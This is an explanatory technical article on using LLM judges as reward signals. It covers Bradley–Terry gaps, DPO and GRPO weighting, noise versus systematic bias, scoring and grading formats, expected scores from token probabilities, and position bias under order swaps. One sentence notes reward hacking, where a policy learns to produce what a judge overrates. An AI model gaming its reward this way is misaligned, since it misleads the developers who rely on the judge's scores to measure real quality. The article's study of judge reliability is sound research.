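# LLM judges as noisy reward signals: position bias, ties and the calibration of graded preference labels

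## How a judge's verdict becomes a reward

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to assess the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to train models, pick the best of several answers and rank competing systems. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the approach its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. One of the 80 open-ended questions they wrote for chatbots asks for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A short program can check the first letters, but nobody knows how to write one that checks whether the post is engaging. Older automatic metrics, which measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer, do not work on such questions either. Human raters can assess these answers, but they are slow and expensive.

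Rewards are easier to assign in mathematics and programming, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. Much recent progress in reasoning models came from training on checks of this kind. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this approach does not carry over directly to tasks where no such check exists. In those tasks, the judge takes the place of the check.

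### One pair of answers, from prompt to number

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue in words a child can follow, and a model writes two answers. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B is longer and reads well, but it includes the false claim that the sky reflects the sea. The developer pastes the question and both answers into a fixed template for the judge model. The template from Zheng and colleagues, reprinted in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), contains instructions to act as an impartial judge, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and give a short explanation followed by one letter: A, B, or C for a tie. The judge's output for one call is its verdict. This is pairwise judging, because the judge sees two answers together. In pointwise judging, the template holds a single answer and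 the verdict is usually a score.

A script then turns the verdict into a number. For a pairwise verdict, it can simply give 1 to the winner, 0 to the loser and 0.5 to each answer in a tie. For a pointwise score s on a scale from 0 to 10, *RankBuffer* (2026) uses 2s/10 − 1, so an 8 becomes 0.6. Medical and scientific questions often come with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the judge returns true or false for each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight. If the criteria weigh 5, 3 and 2 and the answer misses only the second, its reward is 0.7.

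Pairwise verdicts need one more step before they can reward a single answer, because the meaning of a win depends on the opponent. A common solution is to compare every pair of answers to a prompt and reward each answer based on its results. *MatrixReward* (2026) tests several such methods against pointwise scoring. They require more judge calls than pointwise scoring, which needs only eight calls for eight answers. Comparing every pair takes 28 calls, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders.

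The developer then uses the number in one of four ways. It can be a training label, marking which of two answers a model should learn to favour. It can be the reward in reinforcement learning, where the policy (the model in training) writes new answers and the judge scores each one. In best-of-n selection, which involves no training, the developer samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge rates highest. In evaluation, the developer averages the verdicts over many prompts to rank whole systems.

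### The quality gap and the Bradley–Terry model

All four uses rest on some idea of how much better one answer is than another. The standard way to express it is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden quality, and the quality gap Δ is the quality of A minus the quality of B. The probability of preferring A is the logistic function of the gap:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

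If the quality gap Δ is 0.4, then e^(−0.4) is 0.670 and 1/(1 + 0.670) is 0.599, so A has a 59.9% chance of winning the comparison. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Solving the formula for Δ gives Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the preference rate for A, so Δ is on the log-odds scale. Adding five points of quality to both answers doesn't change Δ, so a gap of 0.4 can separate two excellent answers or two terrible ones.

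Even a faultless judge would therefore choose B in four out of ten comparisons at this gap, so some apparent judge error only reflects how close the two answers are. The model is a simplification. It does not allow ties, which need an extended version, and it places all answers on a single scale, so it cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). If a judge favours whichever answer comes first, this bias adds a position shift, β, to Δ.

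The most direct use of the formula is to train a reward model, a language model that outputs one score r per answer. For each labelled pair, training lowers the loss −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), where σ is the logistic function above. If A wins 59.9% of the labels on pairs like ours, the loss is lowest when A's score is 0.4 higher than B's. But suppose the judge favours longer answers and B is longer, so that A wins only 45% of the labels. The fitted gap is then ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2, and the reward model gives the higher score to the answer with the mistake.

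*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train without a reward model. The method, DPO, keeps the same loss but replaces an answer's score r with λ × log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the policy gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen starting copy, and λ sets how closely training holds the policy to that copy. Training on a pair raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, more strongly when the policy's implicit scores rank the loser higher. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important for keeping the model from degenerating. But when the policy already ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label from a noisy judge gets more weight than a correct one. If the policy favours the better answer by an implicit score gap of 2, a correct label gets weight 0.12 and a wrong label 0.88.

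### Rewards relative to a group

A common reinforcement learning method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, the judge scores each, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The groups can be small. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), for example, trains with four answers per prompt and a judge that scores from 1 to 10.

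Suppose a judge scores four answers 8, 6, 6 and 4 out of 10. The *RankBuffer* formula turns these scores into rewards of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.283, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The other common convention for the standard deviation divides by three instead of four, which makes the nonzero advantages ±1.22. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

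A judge that scores every response one point too high does no harm, because subtracting the mean removes the extra point. Dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences, so scores of 6.2, 6, 6 and 5.8 would produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4, even if the 0.2-point differences are noise. According to the textbook, this division gives extra weight to prompts whose rewards vary little, which is why a variant called Dr. GRPO omits it.

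### The same call, a thousand times

Suppose a judge compares the two answers about the sky a thousand times with an identical prompt, and picks A, the better answer, 599 times and B 401 times. A single verdict is wrong about 40% of the time, but the majority of a thousand is almost never wrong. Error that averages out over repeated calls is random noise. Now suppose the judge favors longer answers strongly enough to pick B 600 times. A single verdict is wrong about 60% of the time, and the majority of a thousand is wrong almost every time. Error that does not average out is systematic bias, and in this case the extra calls make the result less accurate.

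Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, put this into a formula. If p is the probability that the judging procedure ranks the worse answer of a pair higher, then p splits exactly into a squared bias p² and a variance p(1 − p). For the two cases above:

| | Chance of a wrong verdict, p | Squared bias, p² | Variance, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
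| Noisy judge, one call | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Noisy judge, majority of 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Biased judge, one call | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Biased judge, majority of 1,000 | about 1 | about 1 | about 0 |

In one experiment, two smaller open models repeatedly scored their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems, using increasing amounts of computation. The variance kept falling, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. This would be expected if repeated scoring corrects errors only on pairs that the judge ranks correctly more than half the time. Extrapolation from these results gives an estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computation grows. Because the models were grading their own work, the exact share may not transfer to other judges.

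In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges each scored the same outputs ten times. Scores from repeated runs of one judge had a standard deviation of about 0.05, while the spread between judges was two to four times as large. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) studied juries made of repeated votes from one model and found that the votes' errors had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 judges. By the usual formula for correlated samples, an unlimited number of such votes carries about as much information as 1.05 independent ones.

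Developers often set the judge's sampling temperature to zero so that it always returns its most probable verdict. Repeated calls then agree almost perfectly, but this mostly hides the noise rather than removing it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the most probable verdict with the average of all possible verdicts, weighted by the probabilities the judge assigns to them. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. The two methods can rank responses differently. For example, a judge may put 55% on a score of 7 and 45% on a score of 4 for one response, and be certain that another deserves a 6. The first response wins on its most probable score of 7 but loses on its average of 5.65.

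What a developer should spend money on depends on whether the judge's errors are mostly noise or mostly bias. More calls and more prompts reduce noise but not bias. To reduce bias, the developer has to change the judging itself by swapping the order of the answers, rewriting the instructions, correcting the scores against trusted labels, or bringing in different judges. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows this for rankings. In its formula for the variance of a benchmark score, every noise term shrinks as the number of questions grows, but the term for the choice of judge does not depend on that number. In its experiment, five models judged one another on the MT-Bench questions of Zheng and colleagues. With one answer per question and one judge, the judge term made up more than 94% of the variance, and three different models came first depending on which model judged.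 Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge but came last in the panel's average.

A judge's errors matter more in training because a policy can learn to produce what the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

### What a judge is checked against

Calling a verdict wrong requires a reference label, which is a more trusted judgment to compare it with. Three kinds of reference label are in use, and all contain errors.

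Human votes are the usual standard for open-ended answers. Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that human agreement on the same benchmark falls to about 63% when ties are included. Human agreement also varies with the task. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters who compared dialogues with dementia patients' caregiving agents reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

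Errors in the human labels distort a judge's measured accuracy. If the judge and the human label are each right 90% of the time on two-way choices, and their errors are independent, they agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, so the judge looks less accurate than it is. If they make the same mistakes, for example because both favor long answers, the judge looks more accurate than it is. Researchers sometimes keep only the clear cases. Wang and colleagues, for example, computed accuracy on the 1,132 of 1,814 MT-Bench comparisons where the human votes were unanimous. This gives cleaner labels but removes the close pairs, where judges probably have the most trouble.

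The choice of agreement measure also matters, because a judge that scores everything one point too high correlates perfectly with the human ratings but never matches them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore tested 54 judges in two steps. Of these, 36 passed a threshold on correlation, and 27 reached the top tier when agreement beyond chance was also considered.

Rule-based correctness checks, such as matching a final answer, take little compute and are repeatable where they are available, but they are narrow. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) observe in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a rule that checks only the answer will pass it. A rule may also reject correct answers when they can take many forms, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* cites work in which a reasoning judge did better than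 a rule-based checker on such tasks.

The remaining option is to use one or more stronger models. Zhang and colleagues took the majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as their gold labels. This scales to any number of verdicts, but stronger judges have biases too. In *When the Judge Changes*, the measured bias towards answers padded with empty text was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and still about 0.13 for MiniMax, a much more capable model. A panel does not fully solve this, because averaging does not remove a bias that all its members share, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge of their own reference.

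## Choosing what the judge may answer: scores, winners, grades and ties

The developer has to decide which verdicts the judge may return before anyone can compare them with reference labels. Given the two explanations of the blue sky, the same judge may pick a winner under one format and declare a tie under another. The format also affects cost, because some formats need far more calls than others when there are many answers to judge.

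### A score for a single answer

For pointwise scores, Wang and colleagues asked for "an integer score from 1 to 9", and Zheng and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench. Unlike a pairwise verdict, scores can show that both answers to a prompt are bad. They also let the developer compare answers that the judge never saw together. But scores are coarse. If the judge gives two good answers an 8 each, the developer can't tell from the scores whether one is better. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to change more than pairwise results when a developer switches to another judge model.

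The evidence for using a finer scale is mixed. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. All raters could use fractions, so only the range of the numbers differed. Agreement between the average human and the average model rating was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the 25 items from MT-Bench, however, 0–10 did best, with 0.570. A judge's ratings also depended on the scale. After Li and colleagues mapped all scores to a common range, a judge's ratings on the three scales agreed at 0.95 on average for toxic text, but only at 0.74 for MT-Bench answers.

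In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested five scoring ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, on 30 combinations of judge and dataset. Each range performed best for at least one combination. In a further test, they used labelled examples to pick the range for each combination and measured the rank correlation with human scores on new examples. The correlation averaged 0.187, compared with 0.181 for always using 1–10 and 0.149 for always using 1–5. Picking the range this way is safer than trusting a default, though the gain over 1–10 was tiny.

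### A winner, with or without a tie

A forced choice gives the judge two options, A or B. The MT-Bench prompt adds C for a tie. Neither format records how much better one answer is than the other, or whether either answer is any good.

The tie option matters most for close pairs. If the quality gap is 0.2 in A's favor, the Bradley–Terry model gives A a 55% chance of winning. A judge that has to choose will pick A about 550 times in 1,000 such pairs, which is enough to show that the model that wrote A is ahead. If the judge can declare ties and calls every such pair a tie, the two models get the same score.

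A forced choice has the opposite fault, because it produces a winner even when the two answers are identical. That label reflects only random noise and the judge's position bias, but anyone who later sees only the label will take it for a real win.

Ties can also make a judge look inconsistent. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a contradiction when a judge calls A and B equal and B and C equal, but picks a winner between A and C. It traces most of the intransitive verdicts in its tests to ties. Some of these cases may not be mistakes. Suppose a judge declares a tie whenever the quality gap is below 0.5, A leads B by 0.3, and B leads C by 0.3. The judge will call two ties and then correctly prefer A to C, because that gap is 0.6.

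### Grades for how much better

Graded verdicts also record how much better the winning answer is. Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts drawn from real use, has five labels. The original judge prompt, printed in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), lists "significantly better" and "slightly better" for each assistant, with "Tie, relatively the same" in the middle. It also instructs the judge to write its own answer to the user's question before comparing the two assistants' answers.

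Someone then has to assign numbers to these labels. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) reports that Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight one as one win and a tie as half a win. The threefold weight is older than Arena-Hard. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes an earlier procedure that used it, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Yorke instead spaced the labels evenly from −2 to 2, so that a strong preference is worth two slight ones, and reached the same conclusions with both rules. Both rules are conventions, though, and the choice between them can decide the winner of a single pair, as an example below shows.

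A scale with an odd number of grades has a midpoint that serves as the tie, while an even number forces the judge to favour one answer, if only slightly. The prompt in *CARE* (2026) has three grades on each side, "far superior", "clearly better" and "slightly better", and tells the judge that "Ties are NOT allowed". The grades are coded 0, 1 and 2 for one answer and 6, 5 and 4 for the other, so if the answers are very close, the judge has to pick 2 or 4. "Slightly better" therefore covers both small real advantages and guesses, and you can't tell which from a single verdict. Because the codes skip 3, the two "slightly better" grades are also two steps apart, while all other neighbouring grades are one step apart.

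Asking for grades can make the judge worse at naming the winner. Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a choice of two, three or five labels, with a short explanation before each verdict. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with a labelled winner, its accuracy was 74.2% with two labels, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. On MT-Bench it was 80.0%, 78.1% and 77.1%. The test favours the two-way choice, since every pair has a labelled winner and accuracy doesn't reflect whether the judge got the strength of the preference right. Still, a developer who doesn't need to know how strong each preference is has little reason to ask for grades.

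### Helpfulness scores and a ranking in one verdict

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge that both scores individual answers and grades them as a pair. The judge is a generative reward model, so it writes out its reasoning before scoring. It reads a conversation and two candidate answers, discusses their strengths and weaknesses, and gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5. It then gives the pair a ranking score on a scale with no midpoint, from 1 (the first answer is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior).

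Both scales match the labels in the judge's training data, which include HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences and their strengths. NVIDIA trained the judge with GRPO, deducting one point of reward for each point of error in either helpfulness score or in the ranking, and ten points for breaking the output format. If the labels are 4 and 3 for helpfulness and 3 for the ranking, and the judge answers 4, 4 and 4, its reward is −2 because the second helpfulness score and the ranking are each off by one. Training therefore encourages the judge to get the strength of the preference right as well as the winner.

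When the judge's verdicts later serve as rewards for a policy, the helpfulness scores do most of the work. If they differ, they stand as they are. If both answers have the same score s, the ranking score r breaks the tie:

first answer = s + (3.5 − r)

second answer = s + (r − 3.5)

Because r is a whole number, it never equals 3.5, so every tie is broken. If both answers score 4 and r is 2, the new scores are 5.5 and 2.5. If r is 3, they are 4.5 and 3.5, which are one point apart, just like untied scores of 5 and 4.

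Oddly, the rule puts five points between two tied answers when the ranking is 1, although untied scores can never differ by more than four. It also ignores the ranking unless the scores are equal, so if the judge scores the answers 4 and 3 but then ranks the second one higher, the contradiction has no effect.

The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. The judge compares each answer with the next one and the last with the first, so every answer is in two matches, once in each position. An answer's basic reward, before an adjustment for length, is the average of its two scores, so scores of 5.5 and 4 give a basic reward of 4.75.

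### What each format costs in calls

Tie options and grades do not change the number of calls. The way the developer groups the answers does:

| Method | Calls for n answers | 4 answers | 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list in one prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pointwise scores | n | 4 | 16 |
| Ring of neighbours | n | 4 | 16 |
| Fixed baseline answer, both orders | 2n | 8 | 32 |
| Every pair, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 120 |
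| Every pair, both orders | n(n − 1) | 12 | 240 |

Comparing fewer pairs loses some information. In a ring, each answer is compared only with its two neighbours, so if the judge only picks winners, a mediocre answer between two bad ones would win both comparisons. NVIDIA's helpfulness scores reduce this problem because they also measure how helpful each answer is. Arena-Hard instead compares every system's answers with those of the same fixed baseline. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) explains that the judge makes each comparison twice, with the positions swapped the second time. But if the baseline is much weaker than all the systems, they will all win nearly every comparison, and the verdicts will hardly distinguish them.

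Putting the whole list into one prompt takes the least compute. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o directly sort the six answers to each MT-Bench prompt, its order agreed with the human preference in 86.8% of pairs, against at most 83.6% for pointwise scoring. But direct sorting showed the most position bias of the three list-based methods they tried, and six answers have 720 possible orders to balance.

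### Reading the probabilities behind the verdict

To average over all possible verdicts instead of taking the most likely one, the developer needs the probabilities that the judge gives to each possible next token. One call is then enough. For a score, the calculation takes three steps. The developer finds the position in the output where the score stands, reads the probability of each allowed score, and rescales these so that they add up to 1. The weighted average is the expected score:

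expected score = Σ k × p(k)

Suppose the judge gives "4" a probability of 0.60, "5" a probability of 0.30, and the remaining 0.10 to tokens that aren't scores. Rescaling the two score probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.667 and 0.333, so the expected score is 4.33. For a yes-or-no verdict, the same calculation gives the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". *Auditing the Judge* (2026) treats the plain yes or no as a one-bit version of this number that produces many ties and loses most of the ranking information.

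The same method works for grades once they have numbers. Take two pairs of answers and a judge with Arena-Hard's five labels, spaced evenly from 2 (A much better) to −2 (B much better):

| Verdict | Value | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | 2 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| A slightly better | 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Tie | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| B slightly better | −1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| B much better | −2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
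| **Most likely verdict** | | Tie | Tie |
| **Mean** | | +0.25 | −0.34 |

A tie is the most likely verdict for both pairs, but the mean favours A in the first and B in the second. Which response the mean favours can depend on the values assigned to the grades. Suppose a third pair has probabilities, from top to bottom, of 0.15, 0.02, 0.45, 0.38 and 0. With evenly spaced values, the mean is −0.06, which favours B. If a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one, the mean is +0.09, which favours A.

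Ties explain most of the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for the mean score over the most likely score. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench without reasoning, switching to the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. The most likely scores were tied on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama. On those pairs, the mean was higher for the right answer 72% and 69% of the time, respectively. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so breaking the ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, for GPT-4o and 6.7 for Llama, compared with measured gains of 4.0 and 7.1.

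Extending the scale from 9 points to 99 did not have the same effect. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied slightly more often, on 20% of pairs, perhaps because it gives a few numbers repeatedly. When GPT-4o compared two answers directly without reasoning, it could not declare a tie, and using the mean raised the result only from 89.7% to 90.5%.

The developer can also average the judge's probabilities across both orders of a pair. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. Each response wins once, but the average probability of 0.65 favours A. With Llama-3.1-8B and three labels, averaging the probabilities before choosing the most likely verdict raised accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%.

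Later work mostly supports using the judge's probabilities to compute an expected score, rather than taking its most likely score. In *TrustJudge*, expected scores on a finer scale reduced conflicts between a Llama-3.1-70B judge's scores and its pairwise verdicts from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Part of this drop occurs because equal scores count as a conflict whenever the pairwise verdict names a winner, and finer scores are less often equal. In *JudgeMoE*, expected scores correlated better with human ratings than the most likely scores did in the majority of valid runs.

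The mean still loses information. *JudgeMoE* gives the example of two judges with a mean of 2, one split evenly between 1 and 3 and the other certain of 2. The mean's accuracy also depends on the judge's probabilities. If they match the distribution of human scores, the mean is the best single guess at the human score in terms of squared error.

Better agreement with people does not guarantee a better reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) trained a small policy on medical questions using the expected ratings of two judges, with more weight given to whichever judge was more certain. The policy scored 0.330 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, slightly below the 0.339 of the best policy trained with a single judge. The score rose to 0.364 only when training also ignored answers on which the two judges strongly disagreed. The experiment does not isolate the effect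 of using expected ratings, because it changed both the number of judges and the way their ratings were read.

Some providers do not reveal token probabilities, and others return only the most likely few. *Judging the Judges* used a scale of 1 to 5 because each rating had to fit in one token and the interface returned the top five tokens. Without access to probabilities, a developer can repeat the call at a nonzero temperature and average the verdicts, but this costs more.

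### Why reasoning sharpens the verdict

Many prompts have the judge write an explanation before its verdict. The verdict probabilities then depend on that explanation. If it concludes that A is better, the judge will almost certainly output "A", however close the decision was.

Suppose 60% of the explanations a judge might write favour A, and that after writing any explanation, the judge gives 99% probability to the verdict it supports. Averaged over all explanations, the probability of A is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. But a developer who reads the probabilities after one explanation sees either 0.99 or 0.01 for A. The uncertainty is now mostly about which explanation the judge will write, so the developer needs to sample several explanations and average the resulting probabilities to estimate it.

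Wang and colleagues measured this sharpening on RewardBench, where the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. When the judges scored one or two answers and the developer took the mean, leaving out the explanation gave higher accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Small judges that had to name a winner directly were an exception. Without an explanation, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench. These tests used short explanations from models of 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about judges trained to reason at length, such as NVIDIA's.

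Yorke saw a related pattern with GPT-4.1 on Arena-Hard. When the judge reasoned first, an identical second run changed 18% to 21% of the outcomes, even at temperature zero, because hosted models are not fully deterministic. When it returned only a label, 2% to 7% changed. The label-only judge also called more ties, 43.5% against 18.5% with the default prompt. The label-only prompt also left out other instructions, including the one to look for errors, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause. The rise in ties would make sense if many label-only verdicts resemble the two pairs in the table above, where a tie is the most likely verdict but one response is more likely to win than the other.

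### Choosing a format by use

A developer should first check whether the judge's token probabilities are available, then try two or three formats on labelled examples from the task. The judge's size is a reasonable guide to which format to try first. Wang and colleagues recommend pairwise choices for large judges and pointwise scores for small ones, in both cases using the mean and not asking the judge for an explanation.

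**Training on preference pairs.** Training a reward model or using DPO requires a winner for each pair. The developer can get one by having the judge choose between the two responses in both orders and averaging the probabilities, which also keeps slight preferences that a tie would erase. Grades are worth requesting only if the training will use the preference strengths and the developer can check them against reference labels.

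**Reinforcement learning with groups.** Expected pointwise scores need one call per answer and break most of the ties that would give GRPO no training signal. They also create meaningless differences, such as 6.01 against 6.00, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn into advantages as large as those from real differences. The developer can drop that division and can also set a tolerance like the one in *TrustJudge*, which treats scores closer than a set distance as tied. If pointwise scores cannot separate the answers, NVIDIA's ring adds direct comparisons without adding calls.

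A developer who only needs the best of 16 answers doesn't have to compare every pair. The developer can score all 16 pointwise and then compare the top three with each other in both orders. This takes 16 + 6 = 22 calls instead of 240. The final comparisons should not allow ties, since the developer has to pick one answer.

When ranking systems, comparing each one with a fixed baseline keeps the number of judge calls proportional to the number of systems. With 500 prompts and each comparison judged in both orders, ten systems need 10,000 calls, while comparing every pair would take 45,000. A tie option does less damage here than in selection, because a tie counts as half a win in an average over many prompts. The developer should fix the value of each grade before seeing the results and publish it with the ranking. Changing the format will not make up for too few prompts. *Ask Which, Not How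 Good* (2026) found pairwise judging more dependable than pointwise scoring, yet with one judge, 37 of 53 published win-rate improvements were still too small to distinguish from noise.

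## Measuring and removing the preference for a position

The first studies of LLM judges found that the order of the answers affects the verdict. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT compare its own answers with those of Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. They could make Vicuna win on 66 of 80 questions by choosing the order. In the same year, Zheng and colleagues reversed the order of similar answers, and only GPT-4, of their three judges, kept its verdict in more than 60% of cases. Newer judges are more consistent, but many still favor one position, and it is not always the first.

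### Separating position bias from noise

An order swap alone cannot separate position bias from random noise. For a pair with a quality gap of 0.4, a judge with no position bias picks A with probability 0.599 on every call. Two independent calls therefore disagree 2 × 0.599 × 0.401 = 48% of the time, whether or not the order is swapped. A developer who ran only the swap would see the verdict change on almost half of such pairs and could easily mistake the noise for position bias.

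In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a judge gives the same verdict when the same prompt is repeated. They collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks, and calculated three numbers for each judge.

Repetition stability is the share of repeated calls with an identical prompt that return the most frequent verdict, averaged over prompts. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. Preference fairness shows which position the judge favours on the remaining pairs, and ranges from −1 for a judge that always picks the first position to +1 for one that always picks the second. The published formula simplifies to (S − F)/n, where S and F are the numbers of pairs on which the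 judge favoured the second and the first position, and n is the total number of pairs. If a judge is consistent on 70 of 100 pairs, favours the second position on 24 and the first on 6, its preference fairness is 0.18.

Repetition stability is easy to overrate. Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times, and with two options the most frequent verdict always gets at least two of the three votes, so even a coin would score 0.75. It is more useful to convert the number into the rate at which two identical calls disagree, which for three two-way votes is 2 × (1 − stability). That rate is directly comparable with the disagreement between orders. The table does this for six of the judges on MT-Bench:

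| Judge | Repetition stability | Identical calls disagree | Swapped orders disagree | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | about 0% | 24% | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | +0.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 8% | 18% | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 8% | 20% | −0.05 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 22% | 43% | +0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 50% | 31% | −0.03 |

For the top five judges, swapping the order of the answers causes far more disagreement than repeating the call, so noise cannot explain the reversals. This conclusion does not extend to Llama 3.1 8B, which failed to return a usable verdict in a quarter of cases.

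In the table, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have a preference fairness of almost zero, even though the order of the answers clearly affects their verdicts. They must favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others, so the preferences roughly cancel in the average. This fits the results on DevBench, where GPT-4 leaned towards the first answer (−0.13) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards the second (+0.22). A fairness score near zero on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe to use on another.

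Consistency also drops when the judge has more answers to choose from. GPT-4o picked the same winner in both orders of a pair 76% of the time, but with three answers in the prompt, it picked the same winner in all three orders only 68% of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 70% to 34%. Part of this drop is expected because three verdicts have to match instead of two.

### The position shift on the log-odds scale

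A small extension of the Bradley–Terry model describes a judge that favours a position. The judge's log-odds for the answer shown first are that answer's quality advantage plus a constant, β:

P(A wins when shown first) = σ(Δ + β)

P(A wins when shown second) = σ(Δ − β)

Here σ is the logistic function and Δ is the quality gap in A's favour. A positive β helps the answer shown first, and a negative β helps the one shown second.

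Suppose Δ is 0.4 and β is 0.6. When A, the better answer, comes first, its log-odds of winning are 1.0 and it wins 73.1% of the time. When A comes second, its log-odds are −0.2 and it wins 45.0% of the time. The average of the two rates is 59.1%, close to the 59.9% that a judge without the shift would give.

If the judge's two calls are independent, the possible outcomes of an order swap have these probabilities:

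| Verdicts in the two orders | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 0.731 × 0.450 | 32.9% |
| B both times | 0.269 × 0.550 | 14.8% |
| First answer both times | 0.731 × 0.550 | 40.2% |
| Second answer both times | 0.269 × 0.450 | 12.1% |

Many developers keep a label only if both orders agree. Here the orders agree on 47.7% of pairs, and the other 52.3% become ties, whose treatment is a question of its own. Among the pairs that survive, A wins 32.9/47.7 = 69.0%. The reason is that the odds from the two calls multiply:

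e^(Δ+β) × e^(Δ−β) = e^(2Δ)

The swap cancels the shift β, as intended, but the gap doubles. A's share of the surviving labels is σ(0.8) instead of σ(0.4), so a reward model trained on them would learn a gap of 0.8 between two answers whose true gap is 0.4. The better answer still gets most of the labels, but its share is too large.

The amount of overconfidence depends on how independent the calls are. GPT-4o's repetition stability of 1.00 suggests that some judges hardly vary from call to call, and such a judge will misread a pair the same way in both orders. In the extreme case, the judge misjudges each pair's gap by a fixed logistic error and then applies β without further noise. It would give the same verdict in both orders on 71.9% of pairs and choose A on 62.6% of those. The labels are still overconfident, though much less so, and agreement between orders is also weaker evidence that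 the verdict is right.

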